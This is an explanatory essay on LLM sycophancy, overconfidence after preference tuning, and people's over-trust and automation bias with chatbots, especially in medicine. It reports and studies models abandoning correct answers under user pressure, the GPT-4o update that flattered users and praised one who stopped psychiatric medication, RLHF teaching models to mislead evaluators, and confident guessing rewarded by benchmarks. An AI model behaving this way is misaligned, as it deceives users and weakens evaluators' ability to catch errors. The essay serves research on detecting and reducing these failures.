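The researchers measured how far the user's suggestion moved a model separately from how strongly the model had favored its original answer, because the number of changed answers depends on both. As an invented example, suppose one model gives the right option a probability of 0.60 and the wrong option suggested by the user 0.20, so the right option's lead is ln(0.60 / 0.20) = 1.1. Another model gives them 0.90 and 0.02, for a lead of 3.8. If the suggestion reduces each lead by 1.5, only the first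 model changes its answer, although the suggestion moved both equally.

Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model's output. Sources had the same order of influence in each base model as in the tuned models derived from it, with a professor's claims having more effect than an unreliable person's. This doesn't have to be flattery, because professors are usually right about their own subjects and a good text predictor should give their claims more weight than a stranger's.

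When a user objected to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every tuned model abandoned right answers more often than its base model did, whatever its initial confidence. When the objection named another option, most tuned models gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because an objection without reasons is weak evidence and should sway a confident answerer less than a hesitant one. If a doctor questions such a model's diagnosis and the model backs down, the doctor therefore learns little about whether the diagnosis was right.

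The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because tuning usually begins with example answers. Yao and colleagues cite one study that found the tendency to give in grew mainly during preference training, and another that found small base models gave in about half the time. Their own models have around seven or eight billion weights, so the results may not hold for the leading systems of 2026.

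Sycophancy may also be several tendencies rather than one. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed kinds in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the kind correctly 57.8% of the time, but the network's activations separated the kinds perfectly from layer 14 onwards. A penalty that suppressed one kind might therefore leave the others in place. But the kinds responded most strongly to different inputs, so the activations could partly reflect the situation the model was in.

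A team at Stanford led by Myra Cheng extended the idea beyond facts to "social sycophancy", in which a chatbot protects the user's self-image. For example, it may tell someone that they behaved well in a quarrel when they didn't. Such cases are harder to score than multiple-choice questions, because a kind answer can be appropriate. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways researchers measure sycophancy and criticises the field for not testing whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

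An overall sycophancy rate can be misleading, even on factual questions. The SycEval benchmark reported a rate of 58% for versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on mathematical and medical questions, but that figure includes cases where the user's pressure moved the model to the right answer.

### Confidence after tuning

If a model is well calibrated, answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Yao and colleagues cite several studies which found that tuned models put more probability on one answer than their base models do, and are overconfident.

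Biased raters are one possible cause, but tuning can do this even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Take a set of cases that look identical to the model, in which answer A is right 70% of the time and B the rest. Suppose the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one earns nothing. A then earns 0.7 points on average and B earns 0.3. With β = 0.1, the odds of A go from 7 to 3 up to

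(7 / 3) × e^(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 127 to 1

The tuned model gives A with a probability of 0.99, although A is still right only 70% of the time. Its answers have improved, because choosing A and B at the old rates would have been right only 58% of the time, but its probabilities no longer match how often it is right. A developer could still train it to say "I'm about 70% sure", and would have to check separately whether that is accurate.

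Tuning can also affect the people who judge the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues reported that human evaluators accepted models' wrong answers more often after RLHF. An invented example shows why approval ratings can hide this:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 1,000 | 700 | 720 |
| Right answers that evaluators accept | 630 | 684 |
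| Wrong answers that evaluators accept | 90 | 168 |
| Approval rate | 72% | 85% |

Approval goes up by 13 percentage points but accuracy by only two, and the evaluators miss 168 errors instead of 90. A company that looked only at the approval rate would think its model had become much better, but the model would be more dangerous for a hospital that relied on staff to catch the errors.

A model can also be too confident that it has understood the question. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) uses "grounding" for how people establish common ground in conversation, for instance by asking what someone meant. Fine-tuning open models on example answers didn't make their grounding more like people's, and preference training made it worse. The models tended to assume common ground instead of checking for it. Preference training could thus connect a model's states with the world,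 as Coelho Mollo and Millière believe, while making the model less likely to ask which of two drugs a patient takes.

### Why guessing pays

Tests can reward confident guessing even without a human rater. Many give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never does worse on average than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this kind of scoring encourages models to make things up.

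The remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and "I don't know" earns nothing, then answering earns on average

p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 0.75. More generally, a penalty of t / (1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, so a test that requires 90% confidence should deduct 9 points for an error.

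Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 10 right, while the other says it doesn't know. Ordinary scoring gives the guesser 70 points and the cautious model 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guesser's 30 errors bring it down to −20, while the cautious model still has 60.

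To respond sensibly to the penalty, a model needs a fairly accurate estimate of its chance of being right. The model above gave A a probability of 0.99 when A was right only 70% of the time. If it relied on that number, it would answer every such question and lose an average of 0.2 points on each. The penalty would therefore help most if developers also used it in training, so that a model that answers too readily learns to decline more often.

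The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Somebody looking for ideas loses little from a bad suggestion, so a low penalty makes sense. For a drug dose, even 75% confidence is far too low. But if the penalty were too high, a model would decline many questions it could probably have answered correctly.

### What developers have changed

Tuning can easily go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o praise trivial messages extravagantly and congratulate a user who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also admitted dismissing concerns that its testers had raised before the release.

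Developers can also change the data or the reward. In 2023, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned models on invented conversations in which the right response was to disagree with the user, and the models became less sycophantic on new prompts. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, and they calculate the smallest correction that stops tuning from making a model more sycophantic. But this correction leaves any sycophancy the base model already had, which Yao and colleagues' results suggest could be considerable.

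Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, and Google said that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than earlier versions. Both companies measured their own models. A relative reduction also doesn't show how often the new model still behaves this way, since a fall from 40% to 10% and one from 4% to 1% are both reductions of 75%.

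When a model is trained on checkable answers, the reward doesn't depend on a rater's judgment. If the reward still favours agreement, Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a badly specified check, since a correct one would distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Such training doesn't seem to have been enough even in mathematics, where checking is easiest. The BrokenMath benchmark gives models plausible but false statements based on competition problems, and the best model tested went along with them 29% of the time. This may be because ordinary practice problems are sound, so a model can rarely earn reward by objecting to the question. A check that gives no reward for "I don't know" also encourages guessing. The companies' figures compare finished models that differ in many ways, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from checkable rewards.

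### Testing accuracy against approval

To test whether tuning now favours accuracy over approval, researchers need cases where the two conflict, because on most test questions the right answer is also the one people like. In medicine, they could use diagnoses that a biopsy later settled, choosing those where the correct answer was unwelcome or sounded hesitant and the wrong one was reassuring.

Testers should run the same model on cases with a known diagnosis before and after tuning, keeping its tools and filters the same. If tuning favours accuracy, the model should get more cases right, and evaluators who don't know the diagnosis should not accept a larger share of its wrong answers than before. If approval rises while accuracy stays level, the model has only become more persuasive.

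Each case should also come with some users who suggest the right diagnosis, some who suggest a wrong one, and some who give no opinion. After the model answers, some would object without giving a reason, while others would cite a test result that counts against the answer. A model that never changed its answer would score well on a sycophancy test but ignore the test result. An accurate model would revise its answer when the evidence warranted it and otherwise keep it, especially when its confidence had been high. Its stated confidence should match its accuracy even on the cases that fool the evaluators.

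The same cases could help test Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. Researchers could look inside the network for a state that tracks the true diagnosis even when evaluators prefer a different one, then alter that state to see whether the answer changes. If the only state that influenced the answer tracked the evaluators' preferences, that would be evidence that tuning had selected for approval.

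Outsiders can already run much of this on open models, as Yao and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions. For a closed model, they would need the developer to provide the version from before tuning.

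## How people come to trust fluent answers too much

Tuning that rewards persuasive answers does the most harm when nobody notices that an answer is wrong. How often people notice depends on them as well as on the model. People over-trust a system when they rely on it more than its accuracy on the task warrants. They can also make the opposite mistake and reject helpful advice, so a study has to count both kinds of mistake to show whether people should be more or less suspicious.

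### Fluency as a sign of knowledge

A clear and detailed answer from a person is fair evidence that they know the subject, because few people can improvise a page about kidney disease. An LLM can write such a page whether or not its facts are right, so fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge in a chatbot.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked 300 people without medical expertise to judge answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online healthcare platform had written some of the answers, and an LLM had generated the others, which physicians had sorted into accurate and inaccurate. According to the published version, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, participants could not effectively distinguish the LLM's answers from the doctors'. They rated the LLM's accurate answers as more valid,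 trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and its inaccurate answers about the same as the doctors'. Doctors may write briefly when answering strangers online, which could explain some of this, since a short correct answer can look less complete than a long wrong one.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) directly tested the effect of explanation length. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with an LLM's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's own confidence from its token probabilities, but did not show participants these figures.

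They compared people's confidence with the model's in two ways. The first was calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy. As an invented example, suppose a user is 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% sure of another 40, of which 50% are right. The calibration error is

0.6 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.16

The second measure was discrimination, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the participants scored only about 0.59 to 0.60.

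The participants' calibration error was also much larger than the models', mainly because of overconfidence on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of that overconfidence, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% right, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual success rate would have seemed overconfident. But this doesn't explain why the participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' own confidence separated the two much better on the same questions.

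In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest responses. But these participants knew little about the subjects. When they answered the same questions themselves after seeing GPT-3.5's answers, they got 51% right, compared with the model's 52%. A specialist might find a mistake in a long explanation that a layperson would miss.

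### ELIZA and the attribution of a mind

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a description of ELIZA, the chatbot that was later used as a control in the 2025 Turing test. ELIZA searched a typed sentence for keywords and rearranged it into a reply. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If someone typed that they were unhappy, ELIZA could put the word into a template and ask how long they had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it sent a stock phrase such as "Please go on". The script suited such a simple program because a therapist can keep asking questions without knowing anything about the patient's life.

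Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. It disturbed him that someone who knew ELIZA was only a program could respond this way. The term "ELIZA effect" now refers to the tendency to see a mind behind such a program.

The ELIZA story is an anecdote, and it is more about confiding in a machine than believing it. Someone can enjoy talking to ELIZA without expecting good tax advice from it. LLMs give people stronger reasons to imagine a mind, because they stay on the subject, refer back to what the user said and write in the first person. A user who imagines a mind may also assume that the chatbot would mention any doubts it had, as an honest colleague would.

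People may trust a system too much because they attribute a mind to it, but they can also do so for other reasons. Drivers who have followed satellite navigation into rivers presumably didn't think the device was conscious. To find out how much attributing a mind contributes, researchers would have to give people the same advice with and without cues that suggest a mind, such as the first person. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and stated confidence of explanations, which can affect trust whether or not people imagine a mind.

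### From one success to the next

Someone who has seen an LLM solve a hard problem may expect it to solve easy ones too, even though its abilities may not be linked the way a person's are.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people use an LLM's answer to one question to judge whether it will get another right. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed LLM would answer a question correctly, then saw how an LLM had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimates. On average, it predicted a 0.46 probability of a change after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

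People are fairly cautious about treating one success as proof of general ability, but the inferences they make can be wrong. After seeing an LLM calculate an economic quantity correctly, some participants became more confident that it would get a basic arithmetic sum right, but Llama 2 got the sum wrong despite answering the economics question correctly.

Because people infer what else a model can do from the answers they have seen, a more capable model can give worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose a user learns that the first model can do only arithmetic and uses it only for that, but sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus and concludes that it can do all three subjects. If there are equally many questions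 on each subject, the first model answers all its questions correctly, while the second answers only two-thirds correctly.

To look for this effect in eight real models, Vafa and colleagues scored pairs of questions with the formula

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is people's confidence that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight given to the model's wrong answers. Someone with this weighting should use the model only when their confidence is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers then divided each model's total by its highest possible total.

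GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50% threshold, 0.569, but the lowest at 99%, 0.379. Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the highest score at 99%, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become falsely confident in larger models, which matters most when errors have serious consequences.

The difference is small, however, and the score doesn't reflect how often a model is wrong, which users care about. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight is on questions the model gets wrong, but dividing by the highest possible total cancels out their number. The two scores mean roughly that people would give either model a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 makes fewer errors than Alpaca, so a user could still be safer with it. The values of b also came from the small language model's predictions, not from people who had judged each pair. The scores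 are mainly evidence that people can't foresee a strong model's failures any better than a weak one's.

### Why people stop checking

People who don't know when a model will fail could still check its answers. But checking takes effort, and if the model is usually right, most checks find no errors.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool, such as a calculator, as part of their own reasoning. In their first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10.

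Two-thirds of the participants could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the others. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles where its advice was right and only 31.5% of those where its advice was wrong. They consulted it about half the time, and when it gave them wrong advice, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence in answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its advice was wrong.

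The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, which some of them would have given anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. It is also hard to tell from answers alone whether people stopped thinking or thought about the puzzle and made the same mistake as the chatbot. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational when a system is usually right. Their participants had little reason to suspect that someone had told a familiar chatbot to mislead them.

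Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

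The doctors who received recommendations with errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the second group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

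Only half of the altered group's cases contained errors, so the effect in those cases was probably larger than the average effect. But every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Doctors whose chatbot made serious mistakes in half their cases would probably learn to distrust it after a few weeks, but they would have less opportunity to learn this if the mistakes were rare.

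An invented example shows why rare mistakes can be a problem. Suppose a system makes errors in 10% of cases and human reviewers catch 80% of them. The share of cases with an undetected error is

0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 2.0%

A better version makes errors in only 2% of cases, but the reviewers have become used to finding nothing wrong and catch only 10% of them. The share is now

0.02 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.8%

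The new version makes a fifth as many errors, but the number that get past the reviewers has fallen by only a tenth, from 200 to 180 in 10,000 cases. If the reviewers had stayed as alert as before, only 40 would get through. A manager who counted the errors reviewers reported would see a fall from 800 to 20 and might think the problem had almost disappeared.

Detection can fall even if the reviewers are conscientious. Suppose they also mistakenly object to 5% of correct answers. With the old system, they rightly object in 8% of cases and wrongly in 4.5%, so 64% of their objections are justified. If they are just as alert with the new system, they rightly object in 1.6% of cases and wrongly in 4.9%, so only a quarter of their objections are justified. People who find that their objections are usually wrong will tend to object less.

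A fall in detection from 80% to 10% is extreme. If detection fell only to 50%, the new version would halve the undetected errors to 1.0%. An institution can measure its own detection rate by slipping cases with known errors into its reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

### Ignoring good advice

People often do worse when they ignore AI, so these experiments don't mean that they should simply trust it less. Shaw and Nave cite research in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, and other research in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

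*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. The doctors who could use an LLM did worse than the LLM alone. They may have rejected good advice or lacked practice in asking the model questions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with non-generative AI systems. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People who used AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, people or AI, by 0.23.

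Much depended on which of the two was better to start with. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. When people were better, the combination did better than either by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments from one study that gave people similar help with different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
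| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The last column is a calculation, not a measurement. It assumes that people and AI err independently and that someone always picks the right answer when either has it. For hotel reviews, this gives 1 − 0.27 × 0.45, or 88%.

With hotel reviews, people would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers, because their changes did more harm than good. With birds, they came close to the best possible result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

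It isn't clear that this holds for LLMs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. AI helped people by a wide margin when it was better than they were, but not when the people were better. Based on the bird experiment, one would expect a clear gain in that case too.

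Combinations of people and AI did better in studies where each handled different parts of the task. Dividing the work this way could plausibly avoid the problem with hotel reviews, where both made the whole judgement and the person had the last word. But other features of those studies may explain the better results. Also, AI agents did the searching and reading for *AutoAnalysis*, and its human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

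### Remedies that researchers have tested

A model's explanations could include how confident it is in each answer. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people had less confidence in an answer when the explanation began with a statement that the model was not sure. To estimate the effect of always matching this wording to the model's own confidence, the researchers kept only the responses in which the two matched. People's calibration and discrimination were both better for those responses.

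However, no participant used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence. The method also works only if the assistant's confidence helps predict whether its answers are right, and tuning can make it a worse predictor. Even people who judge an answer's accuracy better may not make a better decision. Someone who learns that a chatbot is unsure about a drug dose may have no better source. This could be one reason why Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well the two performed together. Explanations made no significant difference in that analysis either, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

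Shaw and Nave tried payment and feedback in their third experiment, with 450 people. Half of them received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows the share of puzzles that people solved:

| | Ordinary conditions | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot's advice right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
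| Chatbot's advice wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With payment and immediate feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong advice, up from 20.0%. This increase overstates the benefit, because payment and feedback improved people's reasoning in general. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by 18.7 percentage points compared with working alone, more than the 11.7 points under ordinary conditions. These baselines are rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. Immediate feedback is also rare in high-stakes work, since a doctor may not learn for months that a diagnosis was wrong.

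Another idea is to make people wait before they can accept an answer. Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, tested the reverse by giving some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it, so having more time didn't make them more suspicious. But when Shaw and Nave combined their experiments, they found that the time limit made people less likely to reject wrong advice and then find the right answer, which happened in about 6% of cases with the limit and roughly 18% without it. A forced delay might therefore help people who already doubt an answer, but do little for those who don't.

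The doctors in Pakistan had all taken a 20-hour training course, but their scores still fell. Without untrained doctors to compare them with, we don't know whether the course made the drop smaller.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had a more encouraging result. It gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three LLMs of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

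The trial can't show which part of the warning helped. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, which other LLMs may recognise more easily than mistakes they would also make. If all the models shared a misconception, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and might trust it more than if there were no light.

### The effect of the word "intelligent"

None of these experiments compared people who had heard a system called intelligent with people who hadn't, so they don't show whether calling a system intelligent changes how much people rely on it.

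There is some indirect evidence that calling a system "intelligent" could make people rely on it more. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. If the word increased trust, it might also increase reliance. But people who trust AI may differ from others in many ways, and a single word may do little to change an attitude formed over years of using such systems.

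Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving three groups the same mixture of right and wrong answers. They would tell the first group that the answers came from an intelligent system, the second that they came from a program that predicts text, and the third how often the system is wrong on similar questions. If the word "intelligent" matters, the first group should accept more wrong answers than the second. The researchers should also count the right answers each group rejects, because a description that made people reject everything would otherwise look like a success. They would need to repeat the test after a month or so, when people would have seen the system's mistakes for themselves and might no longer care how it was described.

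## Whether reliance should depend on the answer

Even if people rely more on a system when it is called intelligent, they may have no good reason to do so. People rely on thermometers and pregnancy tests, which understand nothing, and few would lend money to someone they knew to be intelligent but dishonest. Yet most patients would be alarmed to learn that their surgeon didn't understand anatomy, even if the surgeon's last hundred operations had gone well.

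People who disagree about using LLMs in high-stakes decisions tend to hold one of four positions. Some would rule out any system that lacks understanding. Others point to what people lose by turning down competent help. A third group says that only measured reliability counts. A fourth thinks that some decisions need a person who can give reasons and take responsibility, however accurate the machine is.

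### No high-stakes use without understanding

The case for ruling out such systems is short:

1. High-stakes decisions require understanding or wisdom, and correct calculation is no substitute.
2. Computers, LLMs included, have neither.
3. So people should not leave such decisions to computers.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, published ten years after he described ELIZA, Weizenbaum argued that nobody should give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

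Weizenbaum (1976) opposed some uses of computers however intelligent they were. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to the AI pioneer's harsh review of his book, he wrote that he saw no way to limit how intelligent a computer might in principle become. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs, because a computer cannot learn from life among people as a person does. He opposed psychotherapy by machine even if it "cured" people, pointing out that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too. He feared that the patients would come to see themselves as mere objects.

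His fear about patients is partly a factual claim, though a better test score would not have answered him. Researchers could compare how people see themselves after months with a chatbot therapist, with a human therapist, or on a waiting list. If the chatbot's patients thought no less of themselves than the others did, this objection would be much weaker.

In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith classed both rule-based programs and neural networks as "reckoning", which he contrasted with judgement. A system with judgement answers to the world itself, not just to the data it receives, and it cares whether it is right. Smith wrote that if he saw his coffee cup jump two inches into the air, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had knocked the desk, and would look for the mistake.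 He also observed that we leave childcare to adults because a child might let a catastrophe happen and then protest that he had done everything he was told.

In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Melanie Mitchell endorses Smith's 2019 statement that no approach to AI has begun to deal with judgement. But some later systems do something similar to what Smith did with the cup. For example, a coding system that gets an unexpected test result may look for a bug before accepting it. Smith could reply that nothing is at stake for the system. But a patient has little reason to mind whether a system cares, as long as it reliably notices when something is impossible. A hospital could test that by entering a body temperature of 60 °C in a living patient's record.

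*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* also notes that Smith doesn't say how to separate tasks that need judgement from tasks that need only reckoning. It suggests that a political conception of judgement might supply the boundary. Without one, his distinction is hard to apply. For example, reading a chest X-ray looks like reckoning, but it can require judgement when an apparent shadow on the lung is actually a shirt button.

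Schrier explains in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* that Smith thought current systems lack judgement because the outcome means nothing to them. Smith did not think artificial judgement was impossible. Someone who agrees with him would therefore want evidence that a machine has something to lose, not just more accurate answers.

### Bender's criteria for medicine

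Bender (2023) makes a more practical argument. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture at a children's hospital in Toronto, she set out criteria for using synthetic text. Unless only the form of the language matters, people must be able to check the content thoroughly and efficiently. Fluency must not mislead anyone, and people must be able to identify and filter out bias. The task must not require originality, and any private data must be protected. The model's developers must have used fair labour and no stolen data.

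She then asked of a dozen medical uses whether people could check the output and would have time to. Seven of them show the pattern:

| Use | Can people verify accuracy? | Can they reduce bias? | Do they have time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Writing discharge summaries | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Describing test results | Yes | Yes | No |
| Summarising a patient's visit | Unclear | Unclear | No |
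| Helping doctors diagnose | No | No | Not rated |
| Answering patients' medical questions | No | No | Not rated |
| Helping patients search a vetted database | Yes | Yes | Not rated |

Checking takes so much time and expertise, she concluded, that the output is "almost never useful in a high-stakes setting".

None of these criteria mentions understanding. Bender believes that LLMs have none, but her conclusion would apply to any source of fluent text that makes mistakes, including doctors. That conclusion depends on the premise that someone must check every output. Hospital staff instead test a blood analyser with samples of known values and then rely on its other readings. Bender's own conditions for safe use allow something similar, since they include thorough testing for the intended purpose and a version that doesn't change without notice.

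Her conclusion about diagnosis also seems too general. A doctor can easily check an LLM's suggestion of a rare disease if a blood test can confirm it, but usually can't easily check an answer that nothing is wrong.

In *ChatGP-why*, another lecture that autumn, Bender (2023) said that an LLM used for search is arguably more dangerous at 95% accuracy than at 70%. Research on over-trust suggests that people may well check less when a system is usually right. But in 100 answers, the weaker system makes 30 errors and the stronger one makes five. Even if users of the stronger system caught none of the five, users of the weaker one would have to catch more than 25 of the 30 to be safer. Her claim is more plausible if people use the stronger system for many more questions, or for more serious ones.

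Since her objection is about checking, a trial could answer much of it. Clinicians who check LLM drafts would have to catch nearly all the errors researchers planted and still finish sooner than colleagues who write from scratch.

### The cost of refusing help

Bender asked whether an LLM is good enough to use. Those who stress the harm of refusing to use LLMs ask what people would have instead. They argue that LLMs match experts on some tasks, and that human experts make mistakes and are often unavailable. They conclude that refusing to use LLMs leaves some people worse off, and that a hospital that refuses should have to justify it.

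A hospital can lose much of a model's benefit by organising the work badly. Lin reports that in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could have been due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the model first assessed each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Doctors working this way were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources.

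However, both trials used written cases, in which someone had already chosen which symptoms and results to include. Mitchell says LLMs receive the world "on a silver platter" in the form of human text. A person without a doctor has to describe her own illness and may leave out the symptom that matters. The trials therefore provide the weakest evidence about the people who would gain most from an LLM.

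The harm of a wrong answer also matters. Imagine a district with 1,000 sick people, where the doctors can see only 400 and diagnose 85% of them correctly. That makes 340 correct diagnoses. An LLM that is right 80% of the time would give the other 600 people 480 correct diagnoses, but also 120 wrong ones. If a wrong diagnosis does h times as much harm as a right one does good, the average benefit to each of these people is

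0.8 − 0.2h

This is positive only if h is less than 4. The same accuracy can justify using the system for a rash but not for chest pain, because a wrong guess about a rash may lead someone to buy a useless cream, while one about chest pain may keep them away from hospital until it is too late.

Comparing an LLM with no help at all may also stop being appropriate. If a health service stops recruiting doctors because it has a chatbot, the chatbot should be compared with the doctor it would have hired. People who stress the harm of refusal should reconsider if this happens, or if trials with real patients show that those given an LLM do no better than those with whatever care they already had.

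### Relying on the record

Perhaps the decision to rely on a system need not depend on whether it has understanding or expertise. A patient wants the right diagnosis, and once she knows how often a system is wrong on cases like hers, the word "intelligent" seems to add nothing. Lin recommends asking which tasks a system can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind. Testers should examine the whole product as people use it, including its tools and the surrounding workflow, and check whether the results hold after small changes.

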